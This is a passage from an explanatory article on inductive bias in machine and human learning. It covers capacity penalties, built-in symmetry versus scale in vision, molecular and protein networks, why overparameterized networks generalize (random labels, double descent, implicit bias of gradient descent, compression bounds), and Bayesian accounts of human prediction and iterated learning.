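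The two splits do give the same numbers for ordinary least squares with a linear model. An average of linear functions is also linear, and here it is the best linear function in the space. The line in the table therefore has a squared bias close to 4/45, its approximation error.

The splits also differ in which measures of error they cover. The approximation-estimation split works for any measure. The bias-variance formula works for squared error, and similar formulas exist for some other measures, but it fails when we count misclassifications. Suppose a learner mislabels an object after training on 60% of possible datasets. Its usual answer is wrong, so variance reduces its error by making it right 40% of the time.

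### Letting the data choose the hypothesis space

If the best space depends on the data, a learner could consider several spaces and let the data help to choose. Structural risk minimization does this by adding the capacity penalty mentioned earlier to each hypothesis's training error and choosing the smallest total. The spaces H₁, H₂, H₃ and so on are nested, and before seeing any data, someone gives each one a weight wₖ. The weights add up to no more than 1. As Sterkenburg presents it, the penalty is proportional to

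$$\sqrt{\frac{d_k + \ln(1/w_k) + \ln(1/\delta)}{m}}$$

where dₖ is the VC dimension of the smallest space that contains the hypothesis, m is the number of examples and δ is the accepted risk of failure.

Suppose a classifier calls a number x a member whenever a polynomial in x is positive. With polynomials of degree up to k, the VC dimension is k + 1. Let the weight for degree k be 2^(−k), let δ be 0.05, and take the constant of proportionality as 1 for illustration. Suppose also that the best classifiers of degree 1, 2 and 8 misclassify 20%, 10% and 8% of the training examples respectively, however many examples there are.

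| Degree | Training error | Error plus penalty, 100 examples | Error plus penalty, 10,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 43.9% | 22.4% |
| 2 | 10% | 37.2% | 12.7% |
| 8 | 8% | 49.9% | 12.2% |

With 100 examples, the rule selects degree 2. With 10,000, the penalties are a tenth as large, and the rule selects degree 8. The same method makes the learner more flexible as the number of examples grows.

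Sterkenburg uses the guarantee behind this rule to defend trading some fit for simplicity, without claiming that the world is simple. A learner with a very large hypothesis space needs this trade to get any reliable bound on its error, so anyone who wants the bound has a reason to make the trade.

The guarantee is that, with high probability, the chosen hypothesis is worse than the best one in any of the spaces by at most twice the penalty of the space containing that best hypothesis. Nobody knows in advance which space this is, so nobody can calculate how many examples will be enough. If the sequence of spaces can approximate every possible function, the error eventually approaches the lowest possible value, but this may take arbitrarily long. Sterkenburg notes that this long-run guarantee is weak. A learner that memorizes its examples and answers 0 for everything else also satisfies it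 when the possible inputs can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on.

The theory also doesn't justify any particular sequence. Other ways of arranging polynomials have guarantees as valid as those for arranging them by degree, even though ordering by degree seems natural. If someone divides the quadratic classifiers into the linear ones and the rest, with a weight of 1/2 for each group, the penalty for the linear ones now uses their lower VC dimension, but both penalties also gain a term of ln 2. The guarantee is then stronger than it would be without the division if the best classifier is linear, and weaker otherwise. As with a single space, the sequence has to be chosen before seeing the data.

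The penalty is often hard to calculate in practice because researchers have only loose bounds on the VC dimension. When they have plenty of data, they may choose among the hypothesis spaces by cross-validation instead.

### Images with and without convolution

The trade-off is harder to measure in neural networks. Their error can fall again as they become very large, so researchers can't tell from the number of weights where flexibility becomes harmful. They can still compare networks with strong and weak built-in structure by training them on different amounts of data.

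The best-known comparison is between convolutional networks and *transformers*, the architecture behind most language models. A transformer divides its input into pieces and uses a mechanism called attention to learn how strongly each piece should influence every other. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy et al., 2020) introduced the Vision Transformer, which applies this method to patches of an image. Unlike a convolutional network, it has to learn mostly from data which patches are close together.

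When Dosovitskiy and colleagues trained the Vision Transformer on ImageNet's 1.3 million photographs, it was less accurate than comparable convolutional networks, but it became more accurate than them after training on about 300 million images. Many people took this as evidence that convolution helps when data are scarce but limits a network's accuracy when data are plentiful.

*ConvNets Match Vision Transformers at Scale* (2023) contradicted the second half of that conclusion. Smith and colleagues trained convolutional networks on about four billion images and, with similar amounts of computation, matched the accuracy others had reported for Vision Transformers. Stacked convolutional layers can combine information from the whole image, so the restriction on each layer may add very little approximation error.

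### Rotation symmetry with more computation

Brehmer, Behrends and colleagues (2024), in *Does equivariance matter at scale?*, ran a more controlled test. The task was to predict how three to ten solid objects would move as they fell and collided. If the whole scene is rotated, including the direction of gravity, the correct prediction rotates too. The researchers compared an ordinary transformer with one whose predictions always rotate, reflect and shift with the scene. Neither network's predictions depended on the order of the inputs, and both networks kept each object rigid, so even the ordinary transformer had a considerable bias.

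The test error of both networks followed a *power law*. If C is the number of arithmetic operations in training, the error is roughly F × C^(−γ), where F and γ are constants. The error falls faster when γ is larger. If γ is 0.268, for example, ten times as much computation multiplies the error by 10^(−0.268), or about 0.54.

Brehmer and colleagues estimated exponents of 0.268 for the ordinary transformer and 0.236 for the symmetric one. The uncertainty ranges overlapped, so there was no clear difference in slope. But the symmetric transformer had about half the error at every budget they tested, from 10^16 to 10^19 operations, even when no training example was repeated. If extrapolated, the two curves would meet at around 10^27 operations, a hundred million times the largest budget tested, though the slopes are so uncertain that the curves might never meet.

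The advantage of built-in symmetry grew when Brehmer and colleagues kept the training budget fixed but reduced the number of distinct examples. Augmenting the data with randomly rotated and shifted copies of the examples eliminated this increase, provided that the ordinary transformer went through the data thousands of times.

The two networks also differed in how best to use extra computation. According to the fitted curves, someone with ten times as much computation should make the ordinary transformer about twice as large and train it on about five times as much data, but make the symmetric one almost five times as large and train it on about twice as much data.

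These results are based on counts of theoretical operations, not running time. Two networks with the same count could differ in training time by up to a factor of ten, because current hardware and software suit ordinary transformers better. A twofold advantage in error may therefore matter less in practice than it appears.

### Molecular force fields

Predicting the forces between atoms is a good test of whether such advantages last, because the symmetries are exact and the datasets are now large. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh, who found that the advantage of symmetry grows with scale, trained four kinds of network on up to 34 million molecular structures. All four repeatedly pass information between neighbouring atoms, but they differ in how they represent directions.

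| Network | Representation of directions | Exponent for computation | Exponent for data | Error removed by ten times the computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained | Raw relative positions | 0.142 | 0.31 | 28% |
| EGNN | Arrows that rotate with the molecule | 0.173 | 0.39 | 33% |
| GemNet-OC | Distances and angles among up to four atoms | 0.255 | 0.50 | 44% |
| eSEN | More detailed directional patterns that rotate with the molecule | 0.403 | 0.75 | 60% |

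On these figures, the advantage of the structured networks keeps growing. The order was the same when Ngo and Ravanbakhsh measured training time instead of operations.

They also tried to teach the symmetry to the unconstrained network by adding five rotated copies of each example to the training objective. Training then took six times as much computation, and the exponent for computation did not change. When they used only 1% of the data and repeated it 100 times, augmentation prevented overfitting, but the exponent was again about 0.14.

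Symmetry alone can't account for these differences. EGNN, GemNet-OC and eSEN all build in rotation symmetry, yet their exponents for computation range from 0.173 to 0.403. EGNN's exponent differs from the unconstrained network's by only 0.031. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh found that eSEN improved further when they let it use finer directional patterns.

Tahmasebi and Jegelka's formula for continuous symmetries supports the same conclusion. A molecule with 30 atoms has 90 coordinates, and rotations remove only three dimensions. If the smoothness s is 2, going from 90 dimensions to 87 raises the formula's exponent by about 3%. The measured exponent for data, however, more than doubled between the unconstrained network and eSEN. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh say the change looks too large for reduced dimension to explain. The structured networks seem to benefit from a better way of describing atomic neighbourhoods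 as well as from the smaller hypothesis space.

Other researchers have had more success with weakly structured networks. In *Pushing the limits of unconstrained machine-learned interatomic potentials*, Bigi, Pegolo and colleagues (2026) trained a network without built-in rotation symmetry on large datasets. They report that such networks can be faster and more accurate than constrained ones, although they often need more passes through the data.

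The network that Bigi and colleagues use still has built-in assumptions. It ignores the order in which the atoms are listed, gives the same answer if the whole structure moves, and considers only atoms near one another. Bigi and colleagues explain this choice by estimating how many altered copies of a structure a network would need to learn each symmetry. They assume that predictions can change noticeably over about 0.1 ångström, a tenth of a typical short bond length.

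| Symmetry | Altered copies needed |
|---|---|
| Mirror reflection through a point | 2, including the original |
| Rotation | About 20,000 |
| Shifting a repeating cell 10 ångströms wide | About 1,000,000 |
| Reordering 30 neighbouring atoms | 30!, or about 3 × 10^32 |
| Shifting a structure that doesn't repeat | Infinitely many |

A large dataset contains similar arrangements of atoms in many orientations, so a network can learn rotation symmetry approximately. It could not learn every reordering of the atoms this way from any dataset. Small violations of rotation symmetry are also easy to correct after training, by averaging predictions over several orientations or by randomly rotating the structure at each step of a simulation.

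Kreiman, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Discover Molecular Structure Without Physical Priors*, removed more of the structure. Their transformer receives atomic coordinates, with no built-in rotation symmetry or list of neighbouring atoms. With a billion weights, its accuracy on energies and forces was competitive with that of a physics-based network trained on the same data with a similar amount of computation.

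The transformer learned some of the assumptions that designers usually build in. In its early layers, the attention between two atoms fell roughly with the square of their distance, and most of the decline happened by 6 to 12 ångströms, where many hand-designed networks cut off interactions. Later layers gave more weight to distant atoms. Some learned patterns would have been hard to design in advance, such as attention that depended on whether an atom was the nearest neighbour, the second nearest and so on.

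Kreiman and colleagues also created artificial data in which the energy between atoms fell as 1/r, 1/r² or 1/r⁴, where r is the distance. A small model trained on little data learned attention patterns that fell most steeply for 1/r⁴ and least steeply for 1/r, as they should, but with the wrong exponents. The exponents moved towards the true ones as the model and dataset grew. A learner can therefore find in the data an assumption that the designer left out, but it needs examples and computation to do so.

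### Protein structures

Programs that predict protein shapes have moved in the same direction. AlphaFold 2, which Google DeepMind released in 2021, built three-dimensional geometry into the part of the network that places the atoms. AlphaFold 3 (2024) replaced this part with a general method that starts from random atomic positions and gradually corrects them. AlphaFold 3 learns about rotation from randomly rotated training examples. Brehmer and colleagues cite it as a prominent case where developers saw no benefit from equivariance.

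SimpleFold, which researchers at Apple introduced in 2025, is built mostly from standard transformer layers and leaves out the specialized representation of amino acid pairs that AlphaFold 3 retained. Its accuracy is competitive with that of more specialized programs.

Neither case isolates the effect of geometric assumptions. AlphaFold 3 differs from its predecessor in many ways, including the range of molecules it covers. SimpleFold trained on about nine million structures, most of them predicted by earlier programs that had geometric assumptions, and it may have learned some of that geometry from the data.

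### Why the results differ

Brehmer and colleagues found that the advantage of built-in symmetry stays roughly constant as scale increases, while Ngo and Ravanbakhsh found that it grows. Bigi and colleagues and Kreiman and colleagues found that networks without built-in symmetry can catch up or even do better. These findings are partly compatible, because a comparison at one budget doesn't show how fast each network's error falls with scale. A network whose error falls more slowly can still match another at a particular size.

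The weakly structured networks also differed greatly. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh used a basic network that passes messages between atoms, and its accuracy declined when they added layers. They tried ordinary transformers but couldn't keep training stable as the models grew. Bigi and colleagues used transformers, as did Kreiman and colleagues, who first trained theirs to predict rounded versions of the energies and forces. A low exponent for one unconstrained network is therefore weak evidence about unconstrained networks in general.

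The training conditions probably matter too. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh mostly used each example once and limited their models to what fit in a single processor's memory. Bigi and colleagues allowed more passes through the data, which gives a network more opportunity to learn a symmetry.

Studies disagree about how much a larger network helps when data are unlimited. Brehmer and colleagues found that the ordinary transformer gained more from additional weights, with an exponent of 0.909 against 0.348 for the symmetric one. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh found the reverse, with exponents of 0.28 for the unconstrained network and 0.82 for eSEN. The difference between the tasks may explain these results. Brehmer and colleagues suggest that a few symmetric features describe free fall very efficiently, while collisions require much more computation of an ordinary kind. Predicting forces between atoms may benefit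 from detailed geometric features at every scale. No study has yet trained the same set of networks on both tasks, which would be the most direct test.

All of these comparisons also assume that more data are available. Richard Sutton's argument that general methods win as computation grows depends on the same condition, and *The FIL Hypothesis* points out that this condition often fails when each attempt takes a long time to check. A million checks take 12 days at one second each, but 114 years at one hour each. If a random attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in M attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^M. With p = 0.001, that chance is 63% for a thousand attempts but only 1% for ten. An assumption that raises p to 0.05 increases the chance for ten attempts to 40%.

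The paper tests this idea on writing fast programs for graphics processors, where checking one attempt takes minutes. Its method searches in stages, as a human programmer might, first for a program that runs, then for one that gives correct results, and then for a fast one. It did better than existing methods that didn't use these stages, across language models of different sizes.

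## Why very flexible neural networks can still generalize

The trade-off between bias and variance suggests that a learner flexible enough to fit almost anything will predict badly unless it has a lot of data. Large neural networks often have more weights than training examples and fit those examples perfectly, yet they can predict well on new ones. Much of the research on this puzzle looks for preferences that nobody designed into the networks.

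### Networks that fit random labels

In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) tested how flexible such networks are by training them on random labels. They used the 50,000 training photographs of CIFAR-10, which belong to ten classes, and replaced every label with a random one. Nothing in a picture predicts its random label, so a network can fit these labels only by memorizing them. The table compares four networks they trained without data augmentation or a penalty on large weights.

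| Network | Weights | Random labels: training accuracy | Random labels: accuracy on new images | Real labels: accuracy on new images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception (convolutional) | 1.65 million | 100% | 9.8% | 85.8% |
| AlexNet (convolutional) | 1.39 million | 99.8% | 9.9% | 76.1% |
| Fully connected, three hidden layers | 1.74 million | 100% | 10.5% | 52.4% |
| Fully connected, one hidden layer | 1.21 million | 99.3% | 10.6% | 50.5% |

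All four networks also fitted the real labels perfectly. The training settings were the same for real and random labels, and random labels lengthened training only by a small constant factor. On ImageNet, a larger network fitted 95.2% of the random labels assigned to 1.28 million photographs in 1,000 classes. When trained on the real labels, it classified 59.8% of new images correctly without any of the usual methods for reducing overfitting, and 77.8% with them.

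Zhang and colleagues also proved that a network with one hidden layer of ReLU units needs only 2n + d weights to fit any labels for n different inputs of d numbers each. Their construction first puts the inputs in order along a line. Suppose three inputs lie at 1, 2 and 3, and three units output max(x, 0), max(x − 1, 0) and max(x − 2, 0). The first input activates only the first unit, the second activates the first two, and the third activates all three. The weights can therefore be set one at a time, each fitting one more label without changing the outputs for earlier inputs. For the labels 1, 0 and 1, the weights are 1, −2 and 2.

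If a hypothesis space can fit every labelling of the training inputs, its VC dimension is at least the size of the training set, so guarantees based on VC dimension are useless here. Sterkenburg and colleagues point out that the experiment with random labels also counts against the idea that gradient descent reaches only a small part of the space, because a network that could reach only a few functions would have failed to fit those labels.

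Noisy labels make generalization even harder to explain. Suppose 10% of all labels are wrong at random, so that even a perfect rule disagrees with 10% of new labels. A network that fits every training label has zero training error but at least 10% error on new labels, however many examples it has seen. No theorem that guarantees a shrinking gap between the two errors can apply to this network. The explanation for why it still generalizes has to involve a preference bias among the functions that fit the training labels perfectly.

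### Double descent

As a model grows, its error on new data sometimes falls, rises and then falls again, a pattern called *double descent*. The error usually peaks near the size at which the model is just large enough to fit all its training data. Mikhail Belkin and colleagues drew wide attention to the pattern in 2019, though *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* traces it to at least 1989.

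Linear regression can produce the peak and the second descent. Suppose 100 training outputs are noise with variance 1, unrelated to the p inputs, which are independent and Gaussian. The best prediction is always 0. The learner uses least squares, and when many weight settings fit perfectly, it chooses the one with the smallest sum of squared weights. Its expected squared error exceeds that of the best prediction by p/(99 − p) when p is below 99 and by 100/(p − 101) when p is above 101.

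| Number of inputs | 10 | 50 | 90 | 98 | 102 | 110 | 200 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra error | 0.11 | 1.02 | 10 | 98 | 100 | 11.1 | 1.01 | 0.11 |

With about 100 inputs, the learner has barely enough freedom to match the outputs and often needs huge weights to do it. With 1,000 inputs, it can match the outputs exactly using many small weights, whose effects mostly cancel on new data. If some inputs did matter, keeping the weights small would also weaken the true signal, so the second descent doesn't always end below the lowest point of the first.

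Curth, Jeffares and van der Schaar argue in *A U-turn on Double Descent* (2023) that double descent in simpler models depends on how one counts parameters. They re-examined experiments by Belkin and colleagues with decision trees, boosting and linear regression. In the tree experiment, Belkin and colleagues first allowed a single tree more and more leaves. A tree can't have more leaves than training examples, so they then added parameters by averaging several fully grown trees.

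Curth and colleagues varied the number of leaves and the number of trees separately. With a fixed number of trees, the error followed an ordinary U or L shape as the number of leaves increased. With a fixed number of leaves, adding trees only reduced the error. The double descent came from joining the two curves, and switching from adding leaves to adding trees at a different point moved the peak or removed it.

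The change is harder to see in linear regression. Once there are more inputs than examples, choosing the smallest weights gives the same predictions as combining the inputs into n new features without using the outputs, where n is the number of examples, and then fitting those features by ordinary least squares. Additional inputs can improve the features, but the number of fitted quantities stays at n. Curth and colleagues propose a measure of the *effective* number of parameters, which stops growing once inputs outnumber examples. When they plotted the error against this measure, the curve returned to a more traditional shape.

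*Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* reports an experiment on widening the layers of an 18-layer network that classified small photographs. As the layers widened, the data firmly determined the weights in more directions at first, then in fewer. The number of these directions and the error fell together during the second descent. This supports the view that the number of weights is a poor measure of capacity, but it doesn't explain why training larger networks leads to simpler fits.

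### The implicit bias of gradient descent

In the linear example, an explicit rule made the learner choose the smallest weights. Gradient descent finds the same weights without that rule if it starts from zero.

Take a model that predicts w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ and has one training example, with input (1, 2) and output 5. Every pair of weights with w₁ + 2w₂ = 5 fits it perfectly. If the loss L is half the squared error, its gradient is

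$$\nabla L = (w_1 + 2w_2 - 5) \times (1, 2)$$

Every step therefore moves the weights along the direction (1, 2). With a step size of 0.1, the weights go from (0, 0) to (0.5, 1), then (0.75, 1.5), and approach (1, 2). This is the smallest solution, and it predicts 1 for the new input (1, 0).

A learner that starts at (5, 0) already fits the example. The gradient is zero, so its weights never move, and it predicts 5 for the same new input. From any starting point (s₁, s₂), gradient descent with small steps approaches the nearest solution:

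$$(w_1, w_2) = (s_1, s_2) + \frac{5 - s_1 - 2s_2}{5} \times (1, 2)$$

The two learners have the same hypothesis space, data and algorithm, so the starting point is part of the inductive bias. Zhang and colleagues show that the preference for small weights extends to linear models with many more inputs. When gradient descent starts from zero, each step adds a combination of the training inputs to the weights, and the only perfect fit it can reach this way is the one with the smallest weights.

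A preference for small weights can favour different functions in different architectures, so the way a model represents its functions matters too. Suppose a designer replaces w₁ with 10v₁, so the model predicts 10v₁x₁ + w₂x₂. The model can still compute the same functions, but the gradient now points along (10, 2). Starting from zero, gradient descent ends at about v₁ = 0.48 and w₂ = 0.10, and the prediction for (1, 0) is about 4.8 instead of 1.

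Stopping training early adds another preference. In *Estimating Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning*, Rudoler, Tan and colleagues (2026) estimate such preferences as if they were penalties. If training stops where the gradient of the loss is not zero, they look for a penalty whose gradient cancels it at that point. After one step from zero in the original example, the weights are (0.5, 1) and the gradient of the loss is (−2.5, −5). The penalty (λ/2)(w₁² + w₂²) has the gradient λ × (0.5, 1) there, which cancels the loss gradient if λ is 5. Minimizing the loss plus this penalty would therefore give (0.5, 1). After two steps, the matching λ falls to about 1.7.

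Rudoler and colleagues recovered the penalty that theory predicts for early stopping. They also used the method on deep networks to estimate the effect of *dropout*, which switches off random units during training. The estimate depends on which penalties the researcher tries, and a close match does not prove that training with the penalty would reproduce the original network. Rudoler and colleagues therefore suggest removing the feature being studied, such as dropout, and retraining with the estimated penalty instead.

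### Random search without gradient descent

Researchers can find out how much of a network's preference for simple functions comes from its architecture by removing gradient descent. Mingard and colleagues found that their untrained networks already favoured simple functions. Guess and Check draws random weights until they fit the data, so the resulting networks can be compared directly with those trained by gradient descent.

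*Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues, 2025) reviews conflicting results from experiments with Guess and Check. In 2023, Chiang and colleagues reported that Guess and Check generalized about as well as gradient descent and improved as networks got wider. Peleg and Hein then found confounding factors in that experiment. In their own tests, Guess and Check did worse than gradient descent, and widening the network helped only gradient descent. Gradient descent also did better in the digit experiments by Pakman and colleagues, described earlier.

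Alexander and colleagues answered the question mathematically for a simple model that fills in a table of numbers from a few measurements. The true table has low rank. For example, if its rows are (1, 2) and (3, ?) and the second row is a multiple of the first, the missing number is 6. The model represents the table as a product of matrices. The number of matrices is the model's depth, and their inner dimension is its width.

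They proved that as the width grows, Guess and Check becomes no better than drawing one random table and ignoring the data. In a very wide model, each entry is a sum of many independent random terms, so the entries become almost independent and knowing three of them barely helps predict the fourth. But as the depth grows, Guess and Check approaches perfect accuracy. A product of many random matrices usually stretches one direction much more than the others, which makes it close to rank 1 before the learner sees any data. The result for depth covers only linear models with a particular Gaussian prior. In their experiments, gradient descent generalized well at every width and depth tested.

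*Deep lifts* (Madhow and Wang, 2026) proved a more favourable result for ReLU networks. The learner picks at random among all weight settings, within fixed limits, that fit the data to a given precision. Suppose a small network of width w and depth d can represent the true function, and the learner uses a larger network of width W and depth D. With n examples, the probability of a wrong prediction on a new input is then at most about wdWD/n, ignoring constants and logarithms. This is because settings that reproduce the small network take up far more of the weight space than settings that fit the data but predict badly, as Buzaglo and colleagues had found for weights limited to a fixed list of values.

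Doubling the width W doubles this bound but roughly quadruples the number of weights, so choosing too large a network raises the bound less than the number of weights suggests. The theorem also allows for corrupted labels, which the learner has to fit even though they are wrong. If a share ε of the labels is corrupted, the bound on the error is around Wε, so for a network 1,000 units wide it is informative only if fewer than about one label in 1,000 is wrong.

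The two theorems don't contradict each other, since Madhow and Wang's bound also gets weaker as the network widens if the number of examples stays the same. The theorems also cover different *activation functions* (the function each unit applies to its weighted sum of inputs, such as ReLU).

Changing the activation function while keeping gradient descent gives further evidence about the architecture. In *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (2025), Teney, Jiang and colleagues measured a trained network's complexity by following its output along a straight line between two training inputs and adding up all the rises and falls. For example, outputs of 0, 0, 1 and 1 give a total of 1, while outputs of 0, 1, 0 and 1 give 3. With some other activation functions, gradient descent produced much more complex functions than with ReLU. On an electricity dataset, randomly changing the weights of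 the most accurate trained network produced even more complex functions. Complex functions were therefore common among nearby weight settings, regardless of the path training had taken.

The architecture is a major source of the preference for simple functions. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* argues further that networks can generalize respectably without the optimizer's biases, although these biases can help. Alexander and colleagues' theorem about width is a counterexample, at least for their simple model. Results from Peleg and Hein and from Pakman and colleagues also suggest that gradient descent accounts for a substantial part of some real networks' accuracy. Guess and Check would take far too long to fit a large modern network, so direct comparisons are limited to small ones.

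### Does simplicity explain good predictions?

*Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* explains both double descent and the ability to fit random labels by combining a hypothesis space large enough to fit anything with a soft preference for simple functions. For example, a polynomial of degree 150 with a penalty that increases with each power fits simple data with a reasonable curve, but it can also use the higher powers to fit pure noise perfectly. The paper concludes that neural networks are not unusual in this respect.

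A theorem supports this account. It extends the earlier guarantee for a prior P(h) chosen in advance to hypotheses that make some training errors. With probability at least 1 − δ, every hypothesis h satisfies

$$R(h) \le \hat R(h) + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/P(h)) + \ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

where R̂(h) is its error on n training examples and R(h) is its error on new data. If a trained network compresses to a file of C bits, P(h) can be about 2^(−C). The number of weights does not appear in the formula.

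Suppose n is 50,000 and δ is 0.05. For a network that compresses to 1,000 bits, the square root is about 0.083, so its error on new data exceeds its training error by at most 8.3 percentage points. A network that memorizes random labels from ten classes needs about 3.3 bits per label, or 166,000 bits in all. The square root is then greater than 1, so the theorem guarantees nothing about that network's error on new data. Lotfi and colleagues used a bound of this kind to show, with at least 95% confidence, that a network with millions of weights misclassified no more than 16.6% of new CIFAR-10 images.

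The same reasoning could explain the second descent. Larger networks can take up less memory after training and compression than smaller ones, so the bound can improve as the number of weights grows.

Sterkenburg and colleagues accept such bounds but deny that they link a single function's simplicity to good prediction. The classical theorems concern the capacity of a hypothesis space, not the content of its hypotheses. The compression bound holds for any prior chosen in advance, including one that favours convoluted functions. It is useful only if some function with a high prior probability fits the data, and that depends on the problem. They know of no theorem that establishes the missing link between simplicity and prediction. Calling the preferred function simple doesn't establish it either, since a function's simplicity depends on the language used to describe it.

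Zhang and colleagues classified handwritten digits with a method that chooses the smallest solution that fits the training data perfectly. Transforming the images beforehand cut the error on new digits from 1.2% to 0.6% but increased the size of the solution from about 220 to 390. Size alone was therefore a poor guide to which of the two representations would predict better.

Ebtekar and colleagues raise a similar objection to soft preferences. A learner that can represent every function avoids underfitting, but its preference for some functions over others protects it from overfitting only if it suits the problem.

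Sterkenburg and colleagues consider several ways to justify a preference for simplicity. They find the assumption that the world is simple too sweeping to explain much. Another possibility is that people create simple patterns when they collect, standardize and organize data. The justification might also differ by field. Batterman and Woodward, for example, argue that photographs have particular statistical regularities that deep networks are well suited to finding.

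The compression bound explains how a network that could memorize random labels can still have a generalization guarantee on real ones, but not why real labels allow a compressible fit. Goldblum and colleagues' experiments show that many real datasets are compressible, which supports the preference for compressible fits on those datasets but doesn't justify it for every problem.

### Tasks that need more complex functions

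If the justification for preferring simple functions depends on the problem, that preference should help with some tasks and hurt with others. Teney and colleagues tested this by letting the data determine the activation function. An inner loop trained a network with a fixed activation function, and an outer loop adjusted that function to improve accuracy on held-out examples. The activation function consisted of about 50 points joined by straight lines, so it could take almost any shape.

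On four standard image classification datasets, the learned activation functions were hardly better than ReLU. When the search began with ReLU, it ended very close to GELU, a smooth variant already widely used. When the networks instead had to predict the class number as a quantity, such as 7.0 for a picture of a 7, those with learned activation functions were clearly more accurate and computed more complex functions.

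ReLU networks also did worse than decision trees on most of 16 tabular datasets. In such data, a small change in one column, such as the day of the week, can change the answer abruptly, but ReLU networks tend to produce smooth functions. Learned activation functions closed the gap. However, the best level of complexity varied by dataset, and ReLU did quite well on some.

The difference was largest on 22 algorithmic tasks, such as modular addition, where sums wrap around to zero at a fixed number. A single activation function learned from all the tasks reached an average accuracy of 61.5%, compared with 19.9% for ReLU. These networks were small and fully connected. The search also used examples from the tasks themselves, so a designer might not have found such a function in advance.

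A preference for simple functions can also lead to shortcuts. Teney and colleagues made collages that paired a handwritten digit with a small photograph. During training, either image was enough to predict the label. A ReLU network relied entirely on the digits, and its accuracy was no better than chance when only the photographs were informative. A different activation function made the network use the photographs more, but with enough training it still relied mainly on the digits.

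## The inductive biases of human learners

Researchers can study a neural network's inductive biases by changing its activation function or drawing its weights at random. They can't do this with a person, so they have to infer human biases from behaviour. Griffiths recommends studying inferences from very little data, because these depend most on the learner's prior.

### Predictions from a single number

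Griffiths and Tenenbaum (2006), in *Optimal Predictions in Everyday Cognition*, asked 350 undergraduates to make predictions such as how long a 39-year-old man would live, or how much a film that had taken $10 million so far would earn in total. They compared the answers with a Bayesian model's predictions.

Let t be the number in the question and T the unknown total. If we are equally likely to come across the man or the film at any point, t has a likelihood of 1/T for every total T of at least t, and 0 for smaller totals. The posterior is therefore proportional to P(T)/T when T is at least t. The model's prediction is the median of the posterior, and the rule for finding it depends on the prior:

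- **Film takings** roughly follow a power law, with P(T) proportional to T^(−γ), so most films earn little and a few earn fortunes. The probability that the total exceeds some amount x is (t/x)^γ, which is one half when x is 2^(1/γ) × t. The best prediction is thus a fixed multiple of t, about 1.5 for real films. A film that has taken $40 million should finish with about $60 million.
- **Pharaohs' reigns** roughly follow a distribution with P(T) proportional to T × e^(−T/β). Dividing by T leaves e^(−T/β), and the median is t + β ln 2. The true β is about 9.3 years, so the best prediction adds about 6.5 years to the reign so far.
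- **Lifespans** roughly follow a bell curve with a mean of 75 years and a standard deviation of 16. The best prediction is about 75 for a young man and slightly more than his current age for a very old one.

The students' median predictions were indistinguishable from the model's for lifespans, film takings, film running times, the lengths of poems and the terms of US representatives. For pharaohs, they followed the right kind of rule but added too many years. When Griffiths and Tenenbaum asked 35 other students how long a typical pharaoh reigned, the median answer was 30 years. A model with a prior based on that answer adds about 12 years instead of 6.5, and its predictions closely matched the students'.

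Marcus and Davis (2013), in *How Robust Are Probabilistic Models of Higher-Level Cognition?*, object that Bayesian models of the mind often depend on choices made after the fact. This objection is weak for lifespans or film takings, because the priors came from public records. It is stronger for the time a caller spends on hold, because nobody knew the true distribution and Griffiths and Tenenbaum chose the prior that best fitted people's answers. Such a prior describes what people believe only if they reason in a roughly Bayesian way.

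Mozer, Pashler and Homaei (2008), in *Optimal Predictions in Everyday Cognition*, a reply with the same main title, also pointed out that each student had made only one prediction about each quantity, so the match with the model appeared only in the median of many people's answers. Perhaps each person remembered just two examples, such as the ages at which two relatives died, and gave the smallest one greater than t. The median of many such answers could make it look as if everyone knew the whole distribution.

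### Why chains of learners reveal the prior

Researchers later tested this proposal using *iterated learning*, in which each learner's answers become the data for the next learner. Languages are passed on in a similar way, since children learn from people who once learned the language from others.

Suppose there are two possible languages, A and B. The verb comes before the object in three quarters of A's sentences and one quarter of B's. Every learner gives A a prior probability of 2/3 and hears one sentence from the previous speaker. The posterior probability of A is 6/7 if the verb comes before the object in that sentence and 2/5 if it comes after. The learner then picks a language at random according to these probabilities, which is called *sampling* from the posterior.

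If the previous speaker used A, the learner adopts A with probability 3/4 × 6/7 + 1/4 × 2/5, or about 74%. If the previous speaker used B, the probability is 1/4 × 6/7 + 3/4 × 2/5, or about 51%. When a chain starts with B, the probability of A is 51% for the first learner, 63% for the second and 66% for the third. It approaches the prior, 2/3, from any starting point.

This happens with any set of hypotheses, under mild conditions. Suppose the probability that a speaker holds each hypothesis h already equals its prior P(h), and the speaker produces data d from that hypothesis. The probability that the next learner adopts hypothesis h′ is

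$$\sum_d P(h' \mid d) \sum_h P(d \mid h)\,P(h) = \sum_d P(h' \mid d)\,P(d) = P(h')$$

The prior therefore carries over from one learner to the next. If any hypothesis can eventually lead to any other, the first speaker's influence fades and the distribution of hypotheses along the chain converges to the prior.

The outcome changes if learners always pick the most probable hypothesis. In the example, they would choose A after a verb-first sentence and B after an object-first one, so in the long run each language would appear half the time, even though the prior probability of A is 2/3. If the two languages were more alike, with the verb first in 60% of sentences in A and 40% in B, the same prior would make A more probable after either kind of sentence, so every learner would choose it.

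This affects what we can infer from features that nearly all languages share. *Simplicity and Specificity in Language* argues that weak biases may be enough to produce such universals, so a universal is not good evidence of a strong innate constraint. *Culture and biology in the origins of linguistic structure* argues that cultural transmission does more than bring out whatever is built into the learners, because in simulations the outcome also depends on how much data passes between generations.

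The proof also assumes that all learners share one prior. *Interindividual Variation Refuses to Go Away* reviews work finding that when learners in the same chain have different priors, the outcome tends to reflect the stronger biases.

### Chains of human learners

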